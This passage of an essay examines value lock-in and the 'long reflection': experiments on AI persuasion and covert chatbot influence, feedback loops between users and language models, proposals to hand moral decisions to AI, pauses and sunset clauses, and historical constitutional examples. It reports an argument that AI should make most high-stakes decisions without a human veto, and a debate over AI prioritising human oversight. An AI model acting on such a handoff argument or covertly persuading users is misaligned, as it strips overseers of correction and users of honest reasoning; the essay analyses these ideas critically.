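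Banning manipulation but not persuasion would help, if people could do it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. This distinction works for clear cases. It is harder to apply to an adviser who says only true things but selects them to lead the listener to one conclusion, because she can inspect the reasons she hears but not the ones the adviser left out.

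Gloor's list of ways reflection can go wrong includes "value attacks", in which attackers simulate a person's reflection environment in the hope of influencing her conclusions. For example, an attacker might try thousands of sequences of arguments on simulated copies of her, find one that reliably led them to the attacker's view, and arrange for her to encounter those arguments in that order. The less her starting point determines where she ends up, the more conclusions an attacker could choose from. A similar problem could arise without an attacker if she asked an AI system to search for arguments that persuade nearly everyone, because the search might find arguments that persuade by exploiting features of human minds rather than by being good arguments.

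An AI assistant built to give neutral advice may still favor some views. Gloor observes that nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the assistant has to start with views about how to do it, and other details of its reasoning affect how it words its advice. It might also wrongly believe that it knows its user's values better than she does. Klincewicz and Frank (2018) similarly argue in *Making Metaethics Work for AI* that anyone who designs an AI moral adviser will inevitably build in positions on whether moral truths exist. They think that realist assumptions create greater risks, but that anti-realist ones weaken the motive for building such an adviser.

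If nobody chose an assistant's lean, its influence is a form of drift. But if a company discovered the lean and kept it because it liked the direction, the company would have some control over its users' reflection without having told them anything false.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Recent experiments show that AI systems can already persuade people in text more effectively than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours on average. Compared with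 a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The debaters' results did not significantly improve after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

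The effects on opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The implications for slow moral change depend on how often people have such conversations. If the effect fades at a steady rate over ten months and successive conversations add up, someone who had one every ten months would be only about 2 points from her original view just before each new one, while someone who had one a month would be about 60 points away. The 60-point figure is surely too high, because people would probably move less each time they heard the same case and would also hear from the other side.

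*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closer to testing repeated influence. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

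Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having such effects outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. A long reflection would remove some of this protection, since its participants would be looking for people and systems to argue with. The experiment's eight weeks are also too short to show whether small shifts accumulate. If covert argument moved opinion by 1 point every eight weeks and the effect never faded, the total shift would be 65 points in ten years.

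Both experiments concerned policies, not basic values. People might hold on to their moral convictions more firmly, particularly about something as familiar as slavery. They might be easier to persuade on questions few people have thought about, such as the moral standing of digital minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

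People may also resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. In an assembly that relied on AI advisers, members with this habit might stop testing the advice.

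### Feedback between people and language models

A language model learns from what people write and then influences what they believe, so it may repeat their opinions back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A group of people each estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. They report their beliefs to a language model, which combines them and gives everyone the result. Each person treats the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of her own earlier belief. She therefore counts that belief twice and reports her updated belief with more confidence. The model then passes the error on to everyone else.

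If there are *n* people, the model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ relative to its own, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂, then the group is certain to settle on a false answer when

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

"The Lock-in Hypothesis", a paper by Tianyi Qiu and his co-authors, models a group of people who learn from an AI that also learns from them. The group settles on a false belief if the people and the AI give each other's opinions too much weight. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both weights are above about 0.1, so even quite sceptical users could be at risk. Qiu and his co-authors add that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users.

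The equations also show why such a loop would help someone trying to capture reflection. If both weights are 0.2, the product for 100 people is 4, and evidence from any one round eventually counts about four times as much as evidence from two rounds later, so the earliest rounds largely determine the final answer. The loop itself is a kind of drift, but a party that biased the model's first few answers could permanently affect the result, even if everyone reasoned honestly from then on.

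To see whether something similar happens with beliefs in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 simulated people opinions from an internet debating forum and had them repeatedly consult a simulated authority that had read all their views. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps but were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. But language models played all the people, and they might give way to an authority more easily than humans do. In records of real conversations, the researchers found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions of GPT came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time.

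For slow moral change, this is evidence of a possible mechanism, not a forecast. The mathematical model leaves out conversation between people, fact-checking and anything a language model learns independently of its users, all of which could weaken the loop. It also assumes everyone can keep measuring the correct answer. Moral beliefs are harder to check, so the loop could be harder to break in ethics.

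### Handing moral questions to AI

If AI systems will influence moral reflection anyway, one option is to let the best of them do it and act on the results. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could be more virtuous than people, much better at reasoning and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. On this view, the systems in charge should keep revising their values through philosophical argument instead of preserving those of the twenty-first century. They should pursue the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise a compromise between the views people would reach after ideal reflection.

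Bentham's Bulldog also argues that AI should do more than advise. If a superintelligence told people that wild animal suffering was hugely important, most would probably ignore it. Giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Under this proposal, people would keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe.

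Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before a handoff that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their current values. The systems should also have made good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. To prevent a power grab, an international project could build the systems, or governments could require several companies' systems to agree on a plan.

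Critics can reply that even under these conditions, whoever shapes the systems shapes the outcome. Anyone can check that Carlsen is better at chess than a beginner by seeing who wins. To check whether an AI is good at philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But whoever wrote the benchmark would have to decide what counts as good moral reasoning, and philosophers might give higher marks to a system that shared their assumptions. People would then ask a system that had passed whether its own conclusions were objectively true, so the whole arrangement would depend on the test.

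Agreement between systems is reassuring only if their faults are independent. If each of three systems had an independent 10% chance of serving its maker's ends, the chance that all three did would be 1 in 1,000. If there were also a 5% chance that they shared a bias, perhaps because they had learned from the same text, the chance that all three were biased would be just over 5%.

The case for a handoff also depends heavily on how badly humans would do if they kept control. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that human control would probably achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. Human control would then be worth less than 1% of the best world, so a handoff with a 1 in 50 chance of reaching the best world would be the better bet even if it otherwise produced nothing. Someone who thinks human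 control would achieve half of what is possible should want better than even odds that a handoff would reach the best world. Those odds would need to be higher if a captured handoff could produce something worse than nothing.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handoff should be reversible, and suggests a legal process by which humans could take back control. This would protect people who could see that something had gone wrong, but would do much less for people whose advisers had persuaded them that all was well. MacAskill's earlier proposal that AI should supply arguments while humans keep the final judgement has the same weakness. If people nearly always took the AI's advice, its makers would have most of the power that a handoff would give them.

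### Safeguards

One remedy is to give people several advisers who disagree. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, Manin argues that free speech and a diverse membership do not guarantee that an assembly hears opposing arguments, so institutions should arrange for people to present them. He recommends debates that are separate from electoral competition. An assembly could apply this by giving each side an equally capable AI advocate, so that neither wins merely by producing more claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could still bias these debates by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

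Advisers could also have their users do more of the reasoning. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a 2025 paper on personalised AI advisers, recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser deliberates and decides with the user and confronts her with gaps between her stated values and her behaviour. This is meant to protect her from "value hijacking". It might also counter the passivity that Tomaino observed, although an adviser that chose which gaps to mention would still have some influence over her.

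Limits on persuasion could help too. Slowing AI to human speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but telling it to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief. An accuracy rule would be less useful in ethics, because a fact-checker can show that an ape did not pass a certain memory test but not that apes lack the standing of persons.

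Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about AI persuasion weakens it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots become less persuasive when they disclose that they are trying to persuade. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), which concerned conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

Christiano notes that restricting advertising or shouting would hurt rich people and people whose views sound best in a shouting match, so they might use these advantages while they still could. He suggests that people may need to agree on such limits early if they start to suspect each other of manipulation. Wei Dai replied that a sane civilisation would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but that almost nobody was doing so. Whoever enforced the limits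 would also decide which arguments counted as manipulation, and a world government with that power could itself become a danger.

Dispersing power works only if the separate bodies can check each other. Suppose one body chooses the assembly's members, another supplies its advice and a third decides when it ends, and a hostile party has a 20% chance of capturing each. If controlling any one body is enough to decide the result, the party has a 49% chance of success, so splitting up the work makes capture easier. If the party needs all three, its chance is 0.8%. In the worked model, a society 90% sure of its moral view could accept only about a 4% chance of drift or capture, so the difference between these arrangements could decide whether it should wait. To get closer to the lower figure, the convention could let each body block the others' decisions, choose members by lottery and set the date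 of the final vote in advance.

### Capture at the moment of fixing

A society that skips a long reflection and fixes its values immediately is still open to capture, because somebody has to write those values down. The clause in the US Constitution that protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808 was a concession to delegates from the Deep South, some of whom said their states would not join the union without protection for the trade. A party that wants to control permanent values has to succeed only once, and it knows when and where to try. It could pack the drafting committee, advise the delegates or hurry the vote while it has a majority.

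Fixing values concentrates the risk of capture in a single event, while reflection spreads it over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone captures the founding convention, and a 1% chance per century that someone captures a reflection. The cumulative risk from reflection would reach 10% after about ten and a half centuries, so on these numbers a shorter reflection would be safer than fixing values. People who discovered in time that someone had captured their reflection could also replace the advisers and start again, but they would have to keep living under a captured clause that nobody could amend.

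The danger would remain after the text was in place, because a party that controlled its interpreters could change what "person" meant in practice without altering a word. An AI system that enforced the founders' understanding might prevent this, but its builders would then have the best opportunity for capture, since they could misstate that understanding at the start.

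## Enforcing a pause and limiting commitments in time

Keeping options open requires the power to stop people who would close them. If the founding convention postpones the settlement of other stars for three centuries, it needs an authority that can find and stop anyone who builds a starship early. That authority might outlast its purpose, or the people running it might come to like the pause too much to end it. Robin Hanson considers this a decisive objection to the long reflection. Others have looked for less demanding arrangements, such as a short pause that people may choose to extend, or commitments that expire unless people renew them.

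### Hanson's case against a long pause

Hanson (2021) argues that many small choices can add up, within a few decades, to changes so broad that they would be extremely hard to undo. These choices depend on one another because people share expectations and want similar things. For example, nobody decided that most of humanity should live in cities, but billions of people could not now return to farming villages without vast disruption. Hanson thinks irreversible change of this kind is quite common.

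A society that wanted to prevent such change for centuries would have to control much more than starships. Because ordinary choices add up, governments would have to watch how people work, trade, raise children and use new inventions, whereas they can prevent a nuclear war by watching a few states and materials. Hanson concludes that preventing such change would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

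Hanson also expects that after generations under such a government, with little happening except discussion of values, many people would see a static world as proper and even ideal. Ending the pause would require a strong consensus, so a small group that liked the pause could veto every proposal to end it. The regime might then continue forever, causing the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

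Suppose twenty blocs must all agree before the pause can end. If each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 12%. If growing up in a static world lowers each bloc's chance of agreeing to 80%, the chance that all agree falls to about 1%. A simple majority could end the pause more easily, but it could also take an irreversible step in a bad decade. Ord's suggestion of requiring a large supermajority for steps such as deliberate extinction would also make the pause hard to end if it covered the decision to stop reflecting.

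Hanson's argument is most damaging to the version MacAskill described in 2018, which would keep as many options open as possible. It is less damaging to Ord's, which would delay only bold steps. One defender of the idea replied to Hanson that a long reflection could allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that are irreversible even in principle. Another participant answered that reversibility depends on how hard a change is to undo, and that if difficulty doesn't count, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. But physics makes some other acts irreversible too. For example, no later ship could overtake a self-copying probe that had left for a distant galaxy at close to the speed of light.

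A ban on such launches would leave people free to change almost everything else about their lives, and its enforcers could watch launch sites instead of households. However, it would have to prevent every launch. If each of 200 governments and companies had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching a probe in any year, the chance of at least one launch within a century would be about 86%.

Some technologies would also be easier to delay than others. One reader of Hanson's argument thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 until humanity had decided whether it wanted an ageless society. People want longer lives for themselves. The same reader thought societies might manage to delay technologies that are very expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. That description mostly fits intergalactic probes.

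Another reader pointed out that most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution. This suggests that people could live in a slow world, but it also supports Hanson's fear that they would grow attached to one. Hanson does allow that a society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions.

### Whether safety already settles too much

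Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could become safe without first making the irreversible decisions it meant to postpone. In his view, safety would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power, authoritarian enough to stop people from pursuing their own interests. He also doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy apart from the practical life it is about. Finally, he asks "why would we ever want to stop?" if humanity really could sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years.

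A reader put a similar question to Ord when *The Precipice* came out in 2020. Bostrom has suggested that, if technology became dangerous enough, humanity might be safe only with much stronger preventive policing and global governance. The reader worried that such a system would prevent a long reflection, either by becoming permanently totalitarian or by enforcing so much caution that people stopped thinking freely. AI raised a related problem, because to avoid building disastrously misaligned systems, people might have to make choices they could not easily undo, and so would need some idea of what to value before the reflection began.

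Ord's book contains a partial answer. He warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could make itself secure with the bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. That minimum depends on the technology. Inspectors can watch a limited number of sites if only states can build a dangerous weapon, but enforcement may require monitoring private homes if anyone can build one there.

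### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can count on only ten years in office. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. A group could also deepen its hold in stages, first keeping office and only later fixing particular laws or values. The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone had the means of permanent control, and without anyone planning it. Because AGI may arrive within years or decades, MacAskill thinks escape velocity is probably already possible.

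Doubling helps the leaders because they have to succeed fewer times. Ten terms that begin at ten years and double each time last 10,230 years altogether. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in each term, they would have a 35% chance of keeping power through all ten. If they faced a 10% risk every decade instead, they would have practically no chance of lasting that long. And if each success halved the risk in the next term, their chance of staying in power forever would be about 81%.

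MacAskill proposes making time for reflection by the same process, which he calls bootstrapping. The country that led in AI could pause frontier development for one month, which it could plausibly do alone while keeping its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might decide they needed another month, and after that a few more. They would make each decision with the latest information and better AI advice than anyone has now.

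His other example is a constitutional convention. Once somebody had built aligned, human-level AI, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world that followed. They would have to decide, for example, who may use the resources of space and what rights AI systems should have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then negotiate again. MacAskill leaves open whether the process would take months or, if people insisted on doing all the reflection themselves, thousands of years.

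This answers part of Hanson's objection, because nobody has to create a world government before the first pause. But the pause might still turn into one. At each renewal, the people deciding would have lived under the pause for longer and might be more used to it, so a series of short extensions could lead to the static regime Hanson fears.

### Why the next step might be a good one

Bootstrapping does not favour good aims over bad ones. A pause helps whoever controls it, and a ruler who wants to keep power will use it at least as eagerly as one who wants to think. MacAskill hopes that people who reflected a little would see that they needed to reflect more, so that decision-makers who crossed some minimum threshold would keep going. He considers it at best unclear whether society is wise enough to reflect sufficiently on its largest decisions. It might still be wise enough to pause briefly,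 and then to see that it should pause a little longer.

A would-be autocrat has an advantage when a pause needs repeated extensions, because he already wants every one. Reflective leaders have to be persuaded each time, while others complain about lost money or a shrinking lead. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing to each one-month extension, a pause that started at one month would have a 31% chance of lasting a year. If each extension instead doubled the pause's total length, it would need only four extensions to reach sixteen months, and would have a 66% chance of doing so. Longer extensions make a pause more likely to last, but they give the people who run it more time to entrench themselves.

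The rules for renewal may therefore matter more than the length of the first pause. A government that benefits from delay can always claim that it needs more time to reflect, so it shouldn't be able to extend the pause alone. An agreement could require the consent of the countries that the pause holds back, and could forbid changes to the renewal rule during the pause. These rules would make abuse harder, but they could not make the people deciding as open-minded as MacAskill's argument requires. If those people began below his threshold, a month of discussion might only make them more certain of what they already wanted.

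### Keeping rivals in step

A country can pause on its own only for as long as its lead lasts. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a one-month pause uses up a third of the lead. A longer pause requires an agreement, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes two obstacles to one. Each side would be tempted to speed up secretly and overtake the other, and limits on progress that came only from better software would be hard to enforce. Progress that required new chips and power stations would be easier to limit, because these take time to build and outsiders can generally see them.

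The essay still gives some reasons for optimism. It argues that an economy that doubled every six months would alarm the leaders of both the United States and China, since they are at the top of the existing order and have little reason to gamble on a new one. Each side would also probably discover the other's cheating through spying. The countries would then be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is much easier than in a single round because each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

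Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a month if both pause and 1 if both race, while a country that secretly races as the other pauses gains 5 a month until its rival finds out. If discovery takes a month and both then race permanently, the cheating country gains 2 extra points in the first month and loses 2 in every later month, compared with pausing. It benefits from cheating only if it values each month less than half as much as the one before. But if one month of secret progress would make a country permanently dominant, its rival would have no chance to retaliate, so the agreement is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

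One remedy is to make winning less important. Forethought suggests that the United States could promise to share power and wealth with China and respect its sovereignty if China lets it go first. For the United States, a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain would be much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But China would have to believe the promise, and the plan would create one extremely powerful leader. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a single leading country in which several companies share power and strong safeguards prevent a takeover.

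### Jefferson's nineteen years

People proposed time limits on political commitments long before anyone proposed a long reflection. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. The earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not use up what belongs to those who follow. He reasoned that a man cannot charge his debts to the land he occupied after he dies, and that a generation has only the rights of its members. He concluded that a generation's debts, laws and constitution should end when it does.

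Because people die and come of age every day, Jefferson had to decide when a generation ends. He chose the point when most of the adults alive at a law's passage have died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year and a constant 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He called enforcing a law for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

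The term depends on how long people live. In a rich country today, the same method would give roughly thirty years or more. If medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,400, as in Bostrom's model of superintelligence, the term would be about 970 years, and if nobody died, laws would never expire. Jefferson's rule would therefore offer the least protection if rulers never died, which is when people might need it most. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. It adds that the period could be measured in computation instead of calendar time, which would suit a society whose digital members did centuries of thinking in a few years.

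Jefferson anticipated the objection that later people could repeal laws they disliked. He replied that repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. If a law expires, these obstacles hinder those who want to keep it instead of those who want to end it.

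In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the same obstacles would stop people from renewing good laws. If a renewal failed, most property rights would lapse, and people would struggle violently over what replaced them. Even the possibility of this would lower the value of property as the expiry date approached and discourage steady work. An expiring constitution might leave the country without a government for a time and create factions that would not otherwise exist. It would also never become old enough to earn the habitual respect that Madison thought helps even the most rational government.

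Jefferson was more worried about bad laws that survive, and Madison about good laws that disappear. Suppose three bodies must all approve any repeal or renewal, and each independently judges correctly 80% of the time. If laws last until somebody repeals them, the three bodies will repeal a bad law 51% of the time when it comes before them, and a good law less than 1% of the time. If laws expire, the bodies will renew a good law only 51% of the time and a bad one less than 1% of the time. If keeping a bad law is as harmful as losing a good one, expiry is better only if most laws are bad. But if a bad law could become permanent while people could pass a lost good law again, expiry might be better even if bad laws were rare.

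Madison also argued that the living owe something for the improvements the dead made to the land. He noted that a debt taken on to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, and that nineteen years may be too short to repay it. He thought that society also depends on tacit consent, because without it, laws could not bind people who came of age until they expressly agreed to them. Still, he wanted Congress to keep Jefferson's principle in view as a "salutary curb" on unjust or unnecessary burdens the living might place on their successors.

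### What expiry dates have achieved

The United States never adopted a general nineteen-year limit, but Congress has put expiry dates on particular laws. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, expired in March 1801, and Congress did not renew it. The Federalists who wrote it had set it to expire at the end of President Adams's term, which meant that the next administration could not use it against them. In 2001, Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in 2005. It extended them briefly and made most of them permanent in 2006.

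A much worse example is Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament and was due to expire in 1937. A parliament under complete Nazi control renewed it that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. An expiry date protects people only if those who vote on renewal are free to refuse. Under lock-in escape velocity, rulers would use their first term to make sure that nobody could refuse.

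New York has a milder rule that avoids the gap Madison feared. Every twenty years, the state must ask its voters whether to call a convention to revise its constitution, which stays in force whatever they answer. Voters declined in 1977, 1997 and 2017. A society in a long reflection could likewise ask everyone at fixed intervals whether to continue. This would make it harder for a small group to block the question, though Hanson would expect people who had grown used to the pause to keep voting for it.

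### Intelsat's interim agreements

International bodies can begin on temporary terms too. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, started in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains the bargain behind them. The United States had a large technological lead and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. It got 60.1% of the votes, a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, and an American company, COMSAT, as manager. In return, it promised to negotiate new terms later. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak initial position in the hope of improving it.

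The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and aimed to have them in force by January 1970, but it set no penalty for missing that target. The interim terms would stay in effect until permanent ones replaced them. Satellite services could therefore continue if the talks ran late, but the United States, which wanted to prolong the interim terms, lost nothing by delay. The permanent agreements took effect only in February 1973, three years late.

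When they did, they capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. In the meantime, Intelsat had achieved its goal of global coverage in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept a temporary advantage and later give it up.

It is weaker evidence about AI. The United States could not have run a global system alone, because it needed other countries to build ground stations or let someone else build them. Forethought warns that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. It might also agree to interim terms and then break its promise, because it would be stronger when the time came to renegotiate. Forethought's *Article Series* nevertheless recommends making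 arrangements explicitly interim if a coalition of democracies builds the first AGI, since such a project might become a world government without anyone intending it.

Temporary terms make the most sense for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle. MacAskill includes the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources among these. A new space treaty could require international agreement for non-scientific travel beyond the solar system, and it might meet little resistance while such journeys still seem remote. Countries could also agree on rules that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

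### Germany's unamendable core

The German Basic Law of 1949 fixes a few principles without a time limit and leaves the rest open to amendment by two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament. Under the earlier Weimar constitution, a two-thirds majority could change anything. The Enabling Act passed in that way, after the government had jailed or driven out the Communist deputies. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and commits Germany to human rights. Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state in which the law binds the government.

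Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, so the fixed core has not prevented changes to the rest of it. Nobody has repealed the protected principles, but it is hard to know how much the clause has helped to preserve them, since many democracies have kept similar principles without such a clause.

Governments have found it easier to work around the core than to challenge it directly. In 1968, parliament amended the Basic Law so that the state could secretly monitor people's communications, in some cases without ever telling them, and could replace court review with review by a body parliament appointed. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970. The majority read Article 79(3) narrowly, as barring amendments that abandoned the protected principles but not those that modified how they apply. Three of the eight judges dissented, partly because they thought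 the amendment treated people as mere objects of state power and so violated their dignity.

In 2004, the court also upheld an amendment that let the police bug private homes, but it struck down much of the implementing law because dignity protects a core of private life. The court did not use the clause to strike down any amendment in the clause's first seventy years. The clause has mainly affected how judges interpret other laws. A rule about persons that a convention fixed permanently could work in a similar way.

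The clause may also be escapable, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In 2009, the court left open whether the protected principles would bind even the drafters of that constitution. If they would not, the clause entrenches those principles very strongly against parliament but falls well short of lock-in.

The Basic Law's permanent principles also reflect the time when they were written. The Western Allies, who had to approve the Basic Law, insisted on a federal system, and the states' share in lawmaking received the same formal protection as human dignity. Few people would say that France violates basic morality because it has no such states. Even a short list of permanent principles can thus include an arrangement that mattered mainly to the people who negotiated it.

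### Limits on what people may promise

A society can also restrict the commitments people make for themselves. Christiano worries that people will use AI to lock in poor views. A woman might order her AI systems to run her estate according to her present religion forever, and to ignore her if she changed her mind. If millions of people gave such orders, much of the future could be fixed without a dictator or anyone else deciding to fix it. In 2021, Christiano said he was most inclined to respond with "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make easier. He thought totalitarianism accounted for only a small part of this danger, and was unsure whether a totalitarian society would handle it better or worse than a global democracy.

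English law has limited such commitments since the seventeenth century. The rule against perpetuities restricts how long owners can control what happens to their property after they die. In its classic form, it voids any future claim on property that might not become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner created the claim. But some American states dropped the rule to attract business from wealthy families. South Dakota abolished it in 1983 and Delaware removed it for many trusts in 1995, and people from elsewhere could then set up trusts there. Limits on AI-enforced commitments would come under the same pressure if even one country offered to enforce commitments that the others banned.

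Banning all binding commitments would do harm, because rivals who agree to a pause need to rely on each other's promises. Lawmakers could instead ask whether anyone can still cancel a commitment. Two countries that sign a treaty not to race can release each other if it becomes pointless, but nobody could release the woman's estate from her order. A law using this test could allow the treaty and forbid the order without judging whether her religion was true.

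AI developers make a related choice when they decide what values to give their systems. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but mostly describes values for the models to apply with their own judgement. For now, Anthropic asks the models to prioritize not undermining human oversight, so that people can correct a model whose training has gone wrong.

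Critics of this priority fear that correctable systems will serve whoever controls them, and that power will corrupt those people's values. They argue that a system with good values of its own could help protect everyone against this. Defenders reply that such a system would also have to be good at moral philosophy, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, whereas at least some groups of humans have made philosophical progress and might make more with correctable AI. The two designs may differ less than this suggests, because a correctable system needs many settled values to avoid misleading or manipulating the people who correct it, and a system with settled values could still refer some moral questions to humans.

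## Whether favouring open deliberation is neutral

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that people who want to keep moral questions open have to make some rules hard to change. In the video *What is value lock-in?*, A Happier World draws on his book *What We Owe the Future* to recommend free speech, easier migration, experimental cities with their own laws, and habits such as reflection, empathy and arguing in good faith. The video makers admit that keeping bad values from becoming permanent means locking in values like these, and call this "a paradox we're happy to live with".

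People who reject some of the values behind open deliberation have less reason to welcome it. If open deliberation is one contested ideal among many, a society that entrenches it locks these people into a particular value, which is what its defenders warn against.

### The objection step by step

1. A society can keep moral questions open for a long time only if it entrenches free speech, tolerance, room for experiment and the practice of settling disagreements by argument.
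2. Reasonable people reject some of these.
3. A society that entrenches something reasonable people reject is taking sides against them.
4. So a society that keeps moral questions open is taking sides.

If favouring open deliberation is not neutral, its defenders lose one argument for it, but that does not show that openness is a mistake. At the founding convention, opponents of the ownership clause could not object only that it would impose a contested value on later people, because a clause protecting debate would do the same. They would have to argue that debate deserves protection more than ownership does.

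Even MacAskill's admirers associate his programme with a particular political tradition. Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, welcomes the programme's support for free speech, fairly free migration and political experiments, and recommends it to people who favour limited government and free markets. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people should not lock in "the Western values we have". If the Nazis had won the war, he said, their descendants would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. But many people regard free speech and the freedom to leave one's religion as central Western values.

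Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, grants that openness and flexibility are often controversial values that future generations may regret, but still thinks that keeping possibilities open is the most prudent way to respect later people's autonomy, their ability to run their lives by their own judgement. But someone who thinks people should live by God's judgement, or their ancestors', will not accept autonomy as a neutral reason.

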